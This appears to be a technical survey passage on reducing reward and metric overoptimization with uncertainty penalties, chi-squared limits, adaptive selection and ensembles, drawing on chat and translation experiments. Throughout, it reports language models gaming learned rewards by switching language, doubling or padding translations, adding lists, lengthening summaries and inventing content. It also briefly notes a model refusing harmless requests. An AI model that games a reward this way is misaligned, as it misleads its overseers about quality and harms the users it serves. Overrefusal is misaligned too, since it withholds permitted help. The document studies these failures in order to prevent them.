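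The comparison with random features is the best evidence that the reward model matters. At a mixing weight of 0.8, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.8 points with the reward model's features and by 3.7 points with random ones. But a trained network also represents format and meaning much better than a random one, so it may just be better at recognizing typical answers. A more direct test would apply the same penalty to several reward models. If the penalty tracks a particular model's errors, the version built from that model's own features should work best.

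The theory in the paper doesn't resolve the question, because it assumes that being unusual never makes an answer better. The mathematical model divides an answer's features into a familiar part and an unfamiliar part. True quality depends only on the familiar part, but the learned reward also responds to the unfamiliar one. The penalty therefore removes only error, and the quality lost compared with the best candidate stays below a limit that doesn't grow with N.

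Ordinary best-of-N doesn't deteriorate in this model either. It achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible quality at every N:

1 / √(1 + v)

where *v* is the variance that the unfamiliar part adds to the reward, divided by the variance of true quality. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 71%. The theory therefore explains why a penalty could help, but not the drop from 79.3% to 71.5% in the experiment.

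A developer could build the same penalty for a translation metric by training a small network to reproduce COMET's internal features on ordinary translations. The penalty would probably flag a translation written out twice. It might also favour a literal translation over a good free one. This matters more in translation than in arithmetic, where all correct answers end in the same number.

### Limiting the whole selection

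Huang and colleagues apply pessimism without estimating the uncertainty of any answer. Their method limits how much more often an answer can be selected than the language model would produce it on its own. It then picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely, instead of always taking the top one.

The limit is a penalty on the χ² divergence. For each answer, let *w* be the probability that the selection outputs it divided by the probability that the model generates it. The divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the model's answers. Suppose the model gives an overrated answer 1% of the time, and best-of-100 picks it whenever it appears among the 100 samples, which happens 63% of the time. Then *w* is about 63, and this answer adds about 39 to the χ² divergence. It adds only about 2.6 to the KL divergence, which grows with the logarithm of *w*. The χ² penalty therefore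 discourages making rare answers common much more strongly than a KL penalty does.

This approach works even when nobody knows which answers the reward model overrates. According to Yu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues prove that it is optimal under their assumptions and that its results don't deteriorate as N grows. But it restrains every rare answer, including good ones. Yu and colleagues consider it too cautious in practice and point out that it struggled to beat ordinary best-of-N at the best N.

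Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, go further in defending ordinary best-of-N. They question Huang and colleagues' use of squared error to measure a scorer's accuracy, because doubling every reward changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N chooses. They instead use the pairwise error, which is how often the scorer gives the worse of two typical answers the higher score. They also judge the chosen answers by their win rate against the model's ordinary answers rather than by their average quality.

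Under these assumptions, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, and that the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse than an alternative they propose. They agree that ordinary best-of-N still shows a Goodhart effect when N is too large. Their alternative, which limits rare answers differently, removes that effect in theory.

The disagreement is partly about goals. Average quality reflects how much worse an answer is, while a win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss. Aiming for a high win rate therefore gives little reason to guard against rare disasters.

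Developers should tune N before adding a penalty, because a penalty is worth adding only if it beats best-of-N at its best N. Choosing N and choosing λ both require some outputs of known quality, and the same rated examples can often be used for both.

### Adapting to the scores for each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on how the scores for a particular prompt are distributed. Their method gives each answer a weight based on its score *r*, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1:

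weight = [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

It then draws an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Here λ is a temperature, not a penalty weight, and a smaller λ favours high scores more strongly. As α approaches 1, the weight approaches e^(r/λ), which strongly favours the highest scores. At α = 2, the cautious end of the range, the weight is linear (1 + r/λ). This setting corresponds to the χ² penalty.

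For five answers with equal generation probability and λ = 0.1, the rules choose as follows:

| Score | Best-of-N | α near 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100% | 74% | 31% | 26% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 22% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 6% | 19% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 2% | 15% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 1% | 11% | 15% |
| Average score of the choice | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Limit on average error | 2.24ε | 1.71ε | 1.06ε | 1.02ε |

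The last row shows the largest average error that the chosen answer can have, where ε is the scorer's root mean squared error over the five answers. For best-of-N, this limit is more than twice ε because all of the error could be in the top answer. At α = 2, the limit is barely above ε, but the average score is only slightly better than the 0.71 from choosing at random.

The cautious rule also stops benefiting from more candidates. Suppose 99% of answers score 0.70 and an overrated 1% score 1.00, again with λ = 0.1. With a very large pool, the rule chooses an overrated answer about 17% of the time when α is near 1 and 1.4% of the time when α = 2. Adding more candidates changes neither figure, whereas ordinary best-of-N would choose an overrated answer almost every time. This limit protects against rare scoring errors, but it would make the rule just as unlikely to choose a rare answer that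 deserved its high score.

Hsu and colleagues set α separately for each prompt. They take the K highest scores, where K is about the square root of N, and compute

κ̂ = (1/K) Σᵢ log((1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎))

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th highest score. Then they set

α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀)

with κ₀ equal to the median κ̂ over all prompts. A large κ̂ means that the top scores are much closer to the maximum of 1 than the scores just below them. With 16 candidates, K is 4. If the five highest scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80, κ̂ is 0.72, and with κ₀ = 0.1 the rule sets α to 1.88, which is very cautious. If they are 0.52, 0.51, 0.505, 0.50 and 0.49, κ̂ is 0.04 and α is 1.27.

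They tested this on GSM8K, competition mathematics, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, ordinary best-of-N and the rule with α near 1 eventually lost accuracy. The rule with α = 2 avoided this loss but soon stopped improving. The adaptive rule also avoided the loss, and it reached higher accuracy than the rule with α = 2. The pattern was similar for chat answers judged by a larger reward model. The main results appear as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

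The adaptive rule uses only the scores, not the metric's uncertainty, so it can't distinguish an overrated answer from a good one with the same score. An easy prompt with many excellent answers may also produce a large κ̂ and a cautious choice, although this does little harm when most answers are good. Hsu and colleagues warn that κ̂ is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters.

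Their comparison doesn't include a penalty on individual answers, so it is not clear whether adapting α would beat a penalty based on a good σ̂. A developer could also combine the two by lowering the scores of uncertain candidates, then using the adaptive rule to decide how strongly to favour the highest-scoring ones.

### Early-exit reranking

Zouhar and colleagues use a metric's uncertainty to choose among candidate translations, but they add it to the score instead of subtracting it, because they want to save computation.

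COMET's encoder has 24 layers, and the ordinary metric produces a score only after the last one. Early-Exit COMET produces a score after every layer, along with an estimate of how far that score is from the final one. Because training covers every layer, the scores after layer 5 already have a correlation of 0.65 with the final scores, compared with 0.28 when an ordinary COMET model's regression head is applied to the same layer. The final score's correlation with human ratings drops slightly, from 0.327 to 0.309.

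The selection works as follows:

1. Compute the first layer for every candidate.
2. Convert each estimated error *e* to a standard deviation, σ = e√(π/2).
3. Find the candidate with the highest upper bound, score + γσ, and compute its next layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the computing budget runs out, leaving out candidates that have reached the last layer.
5. Output the candidate with the highest latest score, ignoring σ.

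Suppose candidate A has a provisional score of 80 with σ = 2, and B has 78 with σ = 6. With γ = 1, B has the higher upper bound (84 against 82), so the algorithm computes another layer for B. A lower bound would instead favour A, at 78 against 72. Using the upper bound makes sense here because computing the remaining layers will show whether B's final score is higher. A conservative score penalizes uncertainty about how a human would rate the candidate, which computing more layers can't resolve.

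In the test, the translation model NLLB sampled 200 candidates per source. The alternative was to score a random subset of the candidates in full, using the same total computation. The table comes from Zouhar and colleagues' detailed results. The budget is a share of the computation needed to score all 200 candidates.

| Budget | Average COMET score: early exit | Average COMET score: random subset | Finds COMET's favourite: early exit | Finds COMET's favourite: random subset |
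|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 77.87 | 77.99 | 32.1% | 15.1% |
| 35% | 78.61 | 78.58 | 44.3% | 35.8% |
| 55% | 79.04 | 78.84 | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| 75% | 79.11 | 78.98 | 92.7% | 75.4% |

With 55% of the full compute, early exit comes within 0.07 points of the 79.11 it reaches with nearly all of it. With 15%, it does slightly worse than the random subset, even though it finds the candidate that COMET scores highest twice as often. When it misses that candidate, its choice must therefore be worse on average than the random subset's choice when that misses.

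Since COMET's own final score defines success here, finding a translation that COMET badly overrates counts as a perfect result.

Early exit could still reduce the computation needed for a conservative choice. A system could stop scoring a candidate once the upper bound on its final COMET score falls below the best conservative score among fully scored candidates. This requires two uncertainty estimates, one for how far an early score is from the final score and another for how far the final score is from a human rating. Zouhar and colleagues trained both kinds, but in separate models.

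### The missing test in translation

No published experiment seems to have used a lower confidence bound from a translation metric to choose the output in best-of-N or MBR decoding. The closest results are Glushkova and colleagues' ranking of the worst translations, which flags bad output without choosing a replacement, and the early-exit experiment. In chat, DARC raised human ratings with several cautious selection rules, but its reward model and its method of estimating uncertainty are specific to chat.

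MBR decoding also requires choosing which uncertainty to penalize. A candidate's score depends on comparisons with sampled translations that serve as references. These references differ from one another, which reflects the translation system's uncertainty, and the metric may also misjudge each comparison. An ensemble of metrics can isolate the metric's uncertainty if the system first averages each metric's comparisons over the references, which gives one MBR score per metric. The conservative score is then the mean of these scores minus λ times their standard deviation.

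The order of averaging and estimating uncertainty matters because errors can cancel across references. If each of 100 comparisons has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the metric makes the same error in every comparison, the standard deviation of the average stays at 0.10. Averaging the 100 separate σ̂ values would give 0.10 in both cases and could penalize a candidate for errors that have cancelled.

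The name "uncertainty-aware" can be misleading here. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) averages over several versions of the generating model's weights, which does not address errors in the metric.

A conservative score could help, since human raters found the translations that Kovacs and colleagues selected with a single metric no better than those from greedy decoding. But the candidates came from one competent system, so the metric's uncertainty may have been similar for all of them. The reward-model experiments also suggest that averaging several metrics might bring much of the benefit without an uncertainty penalty.

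A useful test would therefore have people rate the outputs of greedy decoding and the candidates chosen by a single metric, by an ensemble's mean score and by the ensemble's conservative score. All the selection rules would choose from the same candidates, and the test would cover several values of N.

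## Using a conservative score as a training reward

Best-of-N needs about a million candidates to find an output with a probability of one in a million. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. If the metric slightly overrates some kind of translation, the next update makes that kind more common, and the following batch contains more extreme versions of it. After a few thousand updates, an output that was practically impossible at the start can become the usual one.

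Best-of-N would need about 1.3 billion candidates to reach a KL divergence of 20 from the starting model, whereas Zhai and colleagues describe reinforcement learning runs that reached 50 to 100.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how this drift affects a reward model's accuracy. They called a chat response unsupported if it contained any token that would not be expected at that point based on the reward model's training data. They then paired each response with the starting model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the reward model and a larger gold scorer ranked the two the same way. The rankings matched for 75.91% of supported responses but only 58.10% of unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

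Training also rewards the model for lowering the uncertainty estimate σ̂. A lower σ̂ is good if the model has stopped writing text that the metric can't score reliably. But training can also lead the model to write mostly text whose σ̂ is too low, just as selection favours such candidates.

### The training loop

With GRPO, the loop for a translation model looks like this:

1. Sample several translations of each source sentence from the current model.
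2. Give the lowest possible reward to any output that fails a simple check, such as one in the wrong language.
3. Compute μ̂ and σ̂ for the others, and set the reward to μ̂ − λσ̂.
4. Convert the rewards in each group to advantages.
5. Update the model, with a penalty on drift from the starting model.
6. Every hundred updates or so, save the model and translate a fixed set of held-out sentences.

Only step 3 differs from ordinary training. Here is its effect on one group of four translations with λ = 1:

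| Translation | μ̂ | σ̂ | Advantage from μ̂ alone | μ̂ − σ̂ | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 1.34 | 0.73 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.03 | −0.45 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.02 | −1.34 | 0.72 | −0.97 |

Without the penalty, the update makes translation 1 much more likely. With it, the update makes translation 1 less likely and favours translation 2.

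GRPO's rescaling can amplify small differences in the penalty when the translations in a group are nearly equal in quality. Suppose all four score 0.80 and their σ̂ values are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Without a penalty, the group has no effect on the model. With λ = 1, the rewards differ by at most 0.03, but dividing by their standard deviation produces advantages from 1.34 to −1.34, as large as those for real differences in quality. With few dropout passes, the differences in σ̂ can be mostly noise, which the model then learns from. Skipping groups whose μ̂ values barely differ would avoid this.

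The drift penalty in step 5 is separate from the uncertainty penalty. In its usual form, it subtracts

β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

from the reward, where π is the current model's probability of the output and π₀ the starting model's. It takes no account of what the metric knows, so it restrains a useful change as much as a harmful one.

Most of the experiments on conservative rewards use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the expected reward instead of comparing outputs within a group. PPO doesn't necessarily rescale rewards. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that, without rescaling, subtracting a penalty acts like lowering the learning rate. They multiply the penalized reward by a factor that restores its original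 scale. Without such a correction, true quality may decline later in a penalized run only because the model learns more slowly. Plotting true quality against drift as well as against the number of updates helps rule this out.

### What to log

μ̂ and σ̂ need separate logs, because the same rise in the conservative score can come from either.

| Average μ̂ | Average σ̂ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
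| Rises | Rises | The output is becoming less familiar to the metric, and λ may be too small |
| Flat | Falls | The model earns reward by writing safer text, without scoring higher |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Quality is improving, or σ̂ is missing the metric's errors |

Only a scorer that isn't part of the reward can separate the two explanations in the last row. The log should also include the drift from the starting model, the average output length and the share of outputs that fail each simple check. For GRPO, another useful measure is how often the penalty changes which translation ranks first in its group. If it almost never does, the penalty has little effect.

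To set the strength of the penalty, Zhang and colleagues logged the average uncertainty of each batch and, every 100 updates, the average reward on held-out prompts. They tried four settings and chose the one for which uncertainty levelled off late in training and the held-out reward was highest. This method requires no human ratings, but both numbers come from the reward model under optimization, so people still need to rate a sample of outputs from several saved versions of the model being trained.

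### Ensembles and a small drift penalty

Coste and colleagues also trained their language model for 3,000 PPO steps against the five small reward models from their best-of-N tests. They measured the results with the same gold scorer and used no human ratings.

Without a drift penalty, training on the ensemble's lowest score or on a variance-penalized score reduced the Goodhart effect but did not remove it, and both methods ended with higher gold scores than the alternatives. Adding a drift penalty of β = 0.01 removed the effect for both methods without notably reducing performance. For a single reward model trained on noisy labels, removing the effect required β = 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

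The factor of 20 is the best-known result, but it exaggerates the practical difference. In their main comparison, Coste and colleagues used the β that gave each method its best final gold score. With noisy labels, that was 0.01 for the single reward model too, and 0.1 for the plain ensemble mean. The single model therefore did better when it overoptimized somewhat than when a strong drift penalty prevented all decline. The conservative scores avoided the decline without needing a strong penalty.

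They also tracked the variance among the ensemble's scores during training. When the reward was the ensemble mean, the variance rose almost threefold without label noise and about 2.5-fold with it. With noisy labels and a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it rose by only about 20%. This shows that the optimizer responds to the penalty, as expected when variance is part of its objective, but the evidence that the penalty helped comes from the gold scores.

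Coste and colleagues found that the results depended little on λ within a reasonable range. Ensembles of four or five reward models did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The gains persisted when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model they were used to train, although those runs needed 6,000 steps because learning was slower.

A later comparison by Dai and colleagues was less favourable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model against reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and again used a gold scorer to judge the results. They report that ensembles of four were still unreliable on unfamiliar responses, whether they used the variance penalty or the lowest score, and suggest that the members overrated the same responses.

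One method gives the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning to any token without support in the reward model's training data, rather than estimating how wrong a score may be. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values. To identify support, the reward model retains its ability to predict the next token and is trained to do so on the same responses as the scores. The gold score kept rising with all three sizes of reward model. A penalty on drift from the starting model failed at smaller distances, which supports the view that distance alone is a poor guide to where a reward model is reliable. But such a strict rule on tokens could also exclude a good response because it contains an unusual word.

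### Penalizing disagreement among adapters

Zhai and colleagues give another reason why a drift penalty may be too weak. Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer a probability of 1%, and training has lowered this to 0.5%. The logarithm of the ratio is then −0.69, so subtracting β times this number *adds* to the reward. If the reward model also overrates the answer, both terms push its probability back up. The drift term offers no protection until the probability exceeds 1%, when it becomes a penalty again.

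Their method changes both penalties. For the drift term, they square the logarithm, so it can never become a bonus, and optimize it separately from the reward. The reward itself becomes

r̄ − β₂(u − ū)

where r̄ is the average score of the ensemble of low-rank adapters, *u* is the standard deviation of its scores and ū is the average *u* over all earlier outputs. Subtracting ū keeps the penalty centred near zero, so an answer of ordinary uncertainty loses nothing.

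The experiments covered two tasks. The first was summarizing Reddit posts, with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, small reward models and a 6-billion-parameter gold scorer that had also labelled the training data. The second was answering questions as a helpful assistant, with Llama2-7B as both the language model and the base of the reward models.

Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of the uncertainty penalty alone on the summarization task, using four random seeds. Without the penalty, optimizing the ensemble's average score led to significant overoptimization, even with the extra training term that makes the adapters more diverse. With the penalty, uncertainty stayed within a narrow range and the gold score no longer collapsed. The ensemble's own average score ended lower than it had without the penalty, so a developer who watched only that score would have preferred the worse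 model.

The full method also beat ordinary training on both tasks, but that comparison changes the reward model, the uncertainty penalty and the drift penalty at once. In the question-answering task, the gold scorer had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward models it was checking. Zhai and colleagues chose it because it had been trained on more data. All the benefits were measured with gold scorers, and the published curves lack exact figures. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may be too conservative toward good outputs that are only slightly unusual.

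### Uncertainty from the last layer

An ensemble has to score every output several times. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using the reward model's last layer, which turns an answer into a vector of features *e* and multiplies it by learned weights to get the score. The uncertainty is

u = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = cI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum covers all answers in the reward model's training data, *c* is a small constant, and *b* sets the overall size. M records how often the training data contains each combination of features, and its inverse can be computed once before training.

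Suppose there are two features and c = 1. If 100 training answers have the features (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new answer with features (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.10b, and one with (0, 1) has 0.71b. The mathematical argument assumes an infinitely wide network. The formula also takes the features as given, so the uncertainty doesn't account for errors in the features.

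Zhang and colleagues could have subtracted *u* from each answer's score, and they tested that too. Their main method, adversarial policy optimization, instead looks for the last-layer weights that make the model's current answers look worst compared with a set of reference answers, while staying within the range that the training data allow. It then uses those pessimistic weights to score every answer. The result is an ordinary reward minus

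b · eᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where *g* is the average feature vector of the model's current answers minus that of the reference answers. Suppose that *g* is (0, 0.4), so the model has drifted upward in the rare second feature:

| Features of the answer | Penalty on each answer's own uncertainty | Adversarial penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10b | 0 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.57b | 0.57b |
| (1, −0.8) | 0.57b | −0.57b |

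Both methods discourage further drift upward. For an answer that is unusual in the opposite direction, the individual penalty is just as large, but the adversarial method adds a bonus. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is less pessimistic overall. However, it may miss some drift, because the drifts of different answers can cancel in *g* when they point in opposite directions, and those answers then escape the penalty.

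The first tests used a 13-billion-parameter gold scorer and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on data in which 30% of the labels were wrong. Ordinary PPO with no drift penalty showed a clear Goodhart effect on both assistant dialogues and Reddit summaries. Adversarial optimization kept the gold score high and the uncertainty stable. The last-layer uncertainty estimate tracked the gap between the reward and the gold score better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, especially on summaries.

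A second set of experiments used reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 compared the final answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. If it picked the same winner both times, that result was used. Otherwise, three people voted. The table shows how often adversarial optimization won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogues: won, lost | Summaries: won, lost |
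|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75%, 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55%, 39% |
| Individual penalties, last-layer uncertainty | 36.0%, 24.5% | 67%, 30% |
| Individual penalties, ensemble of three | 43.0%, 30.5% | 77%, 20% |
| Individual penalties, adapter ensemble | 65.5%, 19.0% | 84%, 16% |
| Adversarial optimization without reference answers | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |

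The reference answers seem to account for much of the gain on summaries. Adversarial optimization's lead over PPO shrank from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO had them too. Neither its dialogue lead nor its summary lead over PPO with reference answers is large enough to rule out chance on its own, given only 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summary prompts, although both results favor adversarial optimization. Individual penalties based on last-layer uncertainty beat ordinary PPO by 50% to 30% on summaries, but by only 33.5% to 27% on dialogues.

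Zhang and colleagues also chose the final models in a way that favoured their method. For PPO, they took the version with the highest held-out reward, which overoptimization inflates. For adversarial optimization, they looked for a high held-out reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. Some of the benefit may therefore come from stopping at the right time. A developer could apply the same stopping rule to ordinary training without the penalty, but the paper doesn't test this.

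### Learning a distribution of scores

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train one reward model to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The data are ordinary preferences between two answers. The predicted probability that people prefer the first is the average of

sigmoid(z), with z drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂²

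The sigmoid function turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer's mean is higher by 1, the model gives the right choice a probability of 73% when σ is zero and about 65% when the combined standard deviation is 2. If the preferred answer's mean is lower by 1, the probabilities are 27% and about 35%. Training therefore reduces σ for pairs the model ranks correctly and increases it for pairs it ranks incorrectly.

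Sun and colleagues don't use σ directly as the penalty. They define an answer's uncertainty as the average overlap between its score distribution and those of up to a million other answers from the same training run. The measure of overlap is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate:

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

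The final reward is μ − λ × overlap, with λ = 10. This behaves quite differently from a lower confidence bound. Suppose that all the other answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Answer | μ | σ | Overlap | μ − 10 × overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| High score, small σ | 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| High score, large σ | 4 | 3 | 0.52 | −1.2 |
| Low score, small σ | −4 | 1 | 0.14 | −5.4 |

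Among the high-scoring answers, the one with the larger σ receives the larger penalty, as it should. But the low-scoring answer ranks above the typical one because its distribution is easy to tell apart from the rest. An overrated answer with an extreme score and a small σ would receive almost no penalty. The example shows a risk, but real scores may rarely be this far apart.

The penalty helped in experiments that used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to train Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, measured the benefit by comparing the trained model's answers with GPT-4o's. The starting model won 14.6% of its comparisons with GPT-4o.

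| Reward | Best win rate | Training step of the best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five | 47.0% | 896 |
| Variance penalty, five models | 47.8% | 896 |
| Lowest of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| Learned distribution with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The learned distribution delayed the decline compared with the single reward model but didn't prevent it. The delay compared with the ensembles is probably negligible, because all the reported peaks fall on multiples of 64, so 896 and 960 are likely to be neighbouring evaluations. The higher peak is the stronger result, but Sun and colleagues tried several values of λ for their own method and only one for the variance penalty, 0.5, which came from the 2023 experiments with different reward models.

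Other tests suggest that the penalty itself helps. With λ = 0, the results were close to those of an ordinary reward model, so learning a distribution was not enough on its own. With λ = 50, training failed to find a stable strategy. Using σ instead of the overlap also gave worse results. In two published examples, the model trained with the penalty answered harmless requests that the model trained on ordinary rewards refused.

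### What translation systems use instead

Liu and colleagues repaired their translation reward without any uncertainty estimate. An output in the wrong language receives −25, the worst possible MetricX score. Any other output receives

MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score

The alignment score lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the translation adds or omits words. They trained with GRPO, eight translations per sentence and a drift penalty of 0.01. The same drift penalty was in place when MetricX alone drove more than 90% of outputs into the wrong language. (Its strength isn't comparable with the 0.01 in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, because the algorithms and reward scales differ.)

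The weight of 20 serves much the same purpose as λ. On validation data, raising it from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 and lowered xCOMET slightly, from 73.58 to 72.53. At 25, spBLEU fell to 16.66. Liu and colleagues chose the weight by spBLEU because training on a neural metric might have inflated the scores of similar metrics.

Human annotators preferred the trained model to the starting model in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and 51% for English to Kannada. They rated the two equal in 34% and 39%, and preferred the starting model in the remaining 24% and 10% or so. This is direct evidence that training with the complete reward improved translation, although the annotators didn't compare the result with models trained on the simpler rewards.

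An uncertainty penalty might not have fixed the main problem. MetricX receives the source and the translation but not the name of the target language. In one of the paper's examples, the system translated an English sentence into Korean instead of Chinese, and MetricX scored the output −2.36 on a scale from −25 to 0. Nothing in the metric's input showed that Korean was wrong, and fluent Korean may closely resemble its training data, so σ̂ could well be small. σ̂ may also be small for the doubled translations, because a reference that matches the translation is not an unusual input for MetricX. Metric uncertainty has a better chance of catching over-translation.

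In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a Goodhart effect when translating Chinese video subtitles into English. They trained a reward model to distinguish strong translations by GPT-4o from weaker ones by Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the model they wanted to improve. The reward model was right 99.5% of the time, but during reinforcement learning the translation model began to add content that wasn't in the source. The reward kept rising, while the gap to the strong translations, as rated by GPT-4o, narrowed and then widened again.

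One remedy is to keep retraining the reward model. In each round, the current translation model produces new translations, and the reward model learns to distinguish these, along with some outputs from earlier rounds, from strong translations. The translation model then trains on the updated reward. Retraining addresses the reward model's lack of knowledge, which an uncertainty penalty only works around. But it assumes that the strong translation is always better, which becomes doubtful as the translation model approaches the same quality.

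GPT-4o rated the accuracy of the original model's subtitle translations at 2.52, and the rating rose to 2.97 after ordinary fine-tuning on the strong translations. It reached 3.28 after the first round with a retrained reward model, then fell to 3.06 after the next, while the CometKiwi score still rose slightly. GPT-4o had also written the strong translations, so it may favour output that resembles its own.

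Li and colleagues therefore added a second output to the reward model that predicts BLEU. They tested it on WMT data:

| English to Chinese | BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Final round, without BLEU prediction | 30.14 | 71.91 |
| Final round, with BLEU prediction | 39.39 | 72.60 |

Both metrics rise only when the BLEU prediction is included, but BLEU is then part of the target. Otherwise, they move in opposite directions. The paper reports no human comparison of the trained systems, and the reward model doesn't estimate its own uncertainty.

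No published work seems to have trained a translation model on a reward that is lowered for the metric's uncertainty. It is therefore unknown whether σ̂ from COMET or MetricX rises as a translation model starts to exploit the metric, which value of λ would suit such training, and whether people would prefer the resulting translations. The chat experiments make it plausible that the penalty would help, but they used different scorers and mostly relied on other models to judge the results.

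A convenient first experiment would replace the word-alignment reward used by Liu and colleagues with an uncertainty penalty, to test whether σ̂ can detect over-translation without a dedicated rule. The comparison would also need a run that uses the same ensemble's average score without the penalty.

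## How the penalty fails and how to check whether it worked

A conservative score fails when the uncertainty estimate is small on outputs that the metric overrates, because the optimizer can exploit the metric as if there were no penalty. It also fails when the estimate is large on good but unusual outputs, because the penalty pushes the system toward dull ones. Increasing λ does little to fix the first problem and makes the second worse, so a developer needs to know which one is occurring.

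### Errors that every copy shares

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data. This gave them 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

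On ordinary test examples, the 25 models were almost interchangeable. The largest ones agreed with human preferences between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Selection made them diverge. Eisenstein and colleagues had one model choose the best of *n* summaries and then scored the winner with the others:

| n | Score from the model that chose | From models with the same pretraining | From models with different pretraining |
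|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, models with different pretraining from the model that chose the winner scored it 0.53 lower than that model did, but models with the same pretraining scored it only 0.25 lower. Comparing only models with the same pretraining therefore missed more than half of the disagreement, and over 70% for the two smaller sizes. COMET ensembles usually share a pretrained encoder, so their σ̂ may be too small for the translations most likely to be selected.

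The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beats one from the starting model, according to T5-XXL, a larger reward model. The penalized score is the mean minus one standard deviation.

| Size | Single model | Shared pretraining: mean | Shared: penalized | Separate pretraining: mean | Separate: penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
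| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 89.5% |

Separate pretraining added two to four points to the mean. The penalty added at most one point, and it made almost no difference with the larger models. On assistant dialogues, it was slightly harmful at every model size.

Reinforcement learning produced a clear Goodhart effect, especially with the smallest reward models. On dialogues, a single small model with a drift penalty of 0.025 led to a final T5-XXL score of −0.35, and doubling the drift penalty raised the score to 1.03. For small ensembles, the uncertainty penalty raised the score from 0.04 to 0.24 when the models shared pretraining, but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 when they were pretrained separately. These figures may partly reflect chance, because the paper gives only one result per setting. They are still much less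 favourable to the uncertainty penalty than the 2023 results of Coste and colleagues, whose reward models learned from another model's choices instead of real human preferences.

Eisenstein and colleagues also identified specific flaws that all the members rewarded. In training on dialogues, the share of answers formatted as a list rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. All these changes also appeared when the reward was the average of five separately pretrained models.

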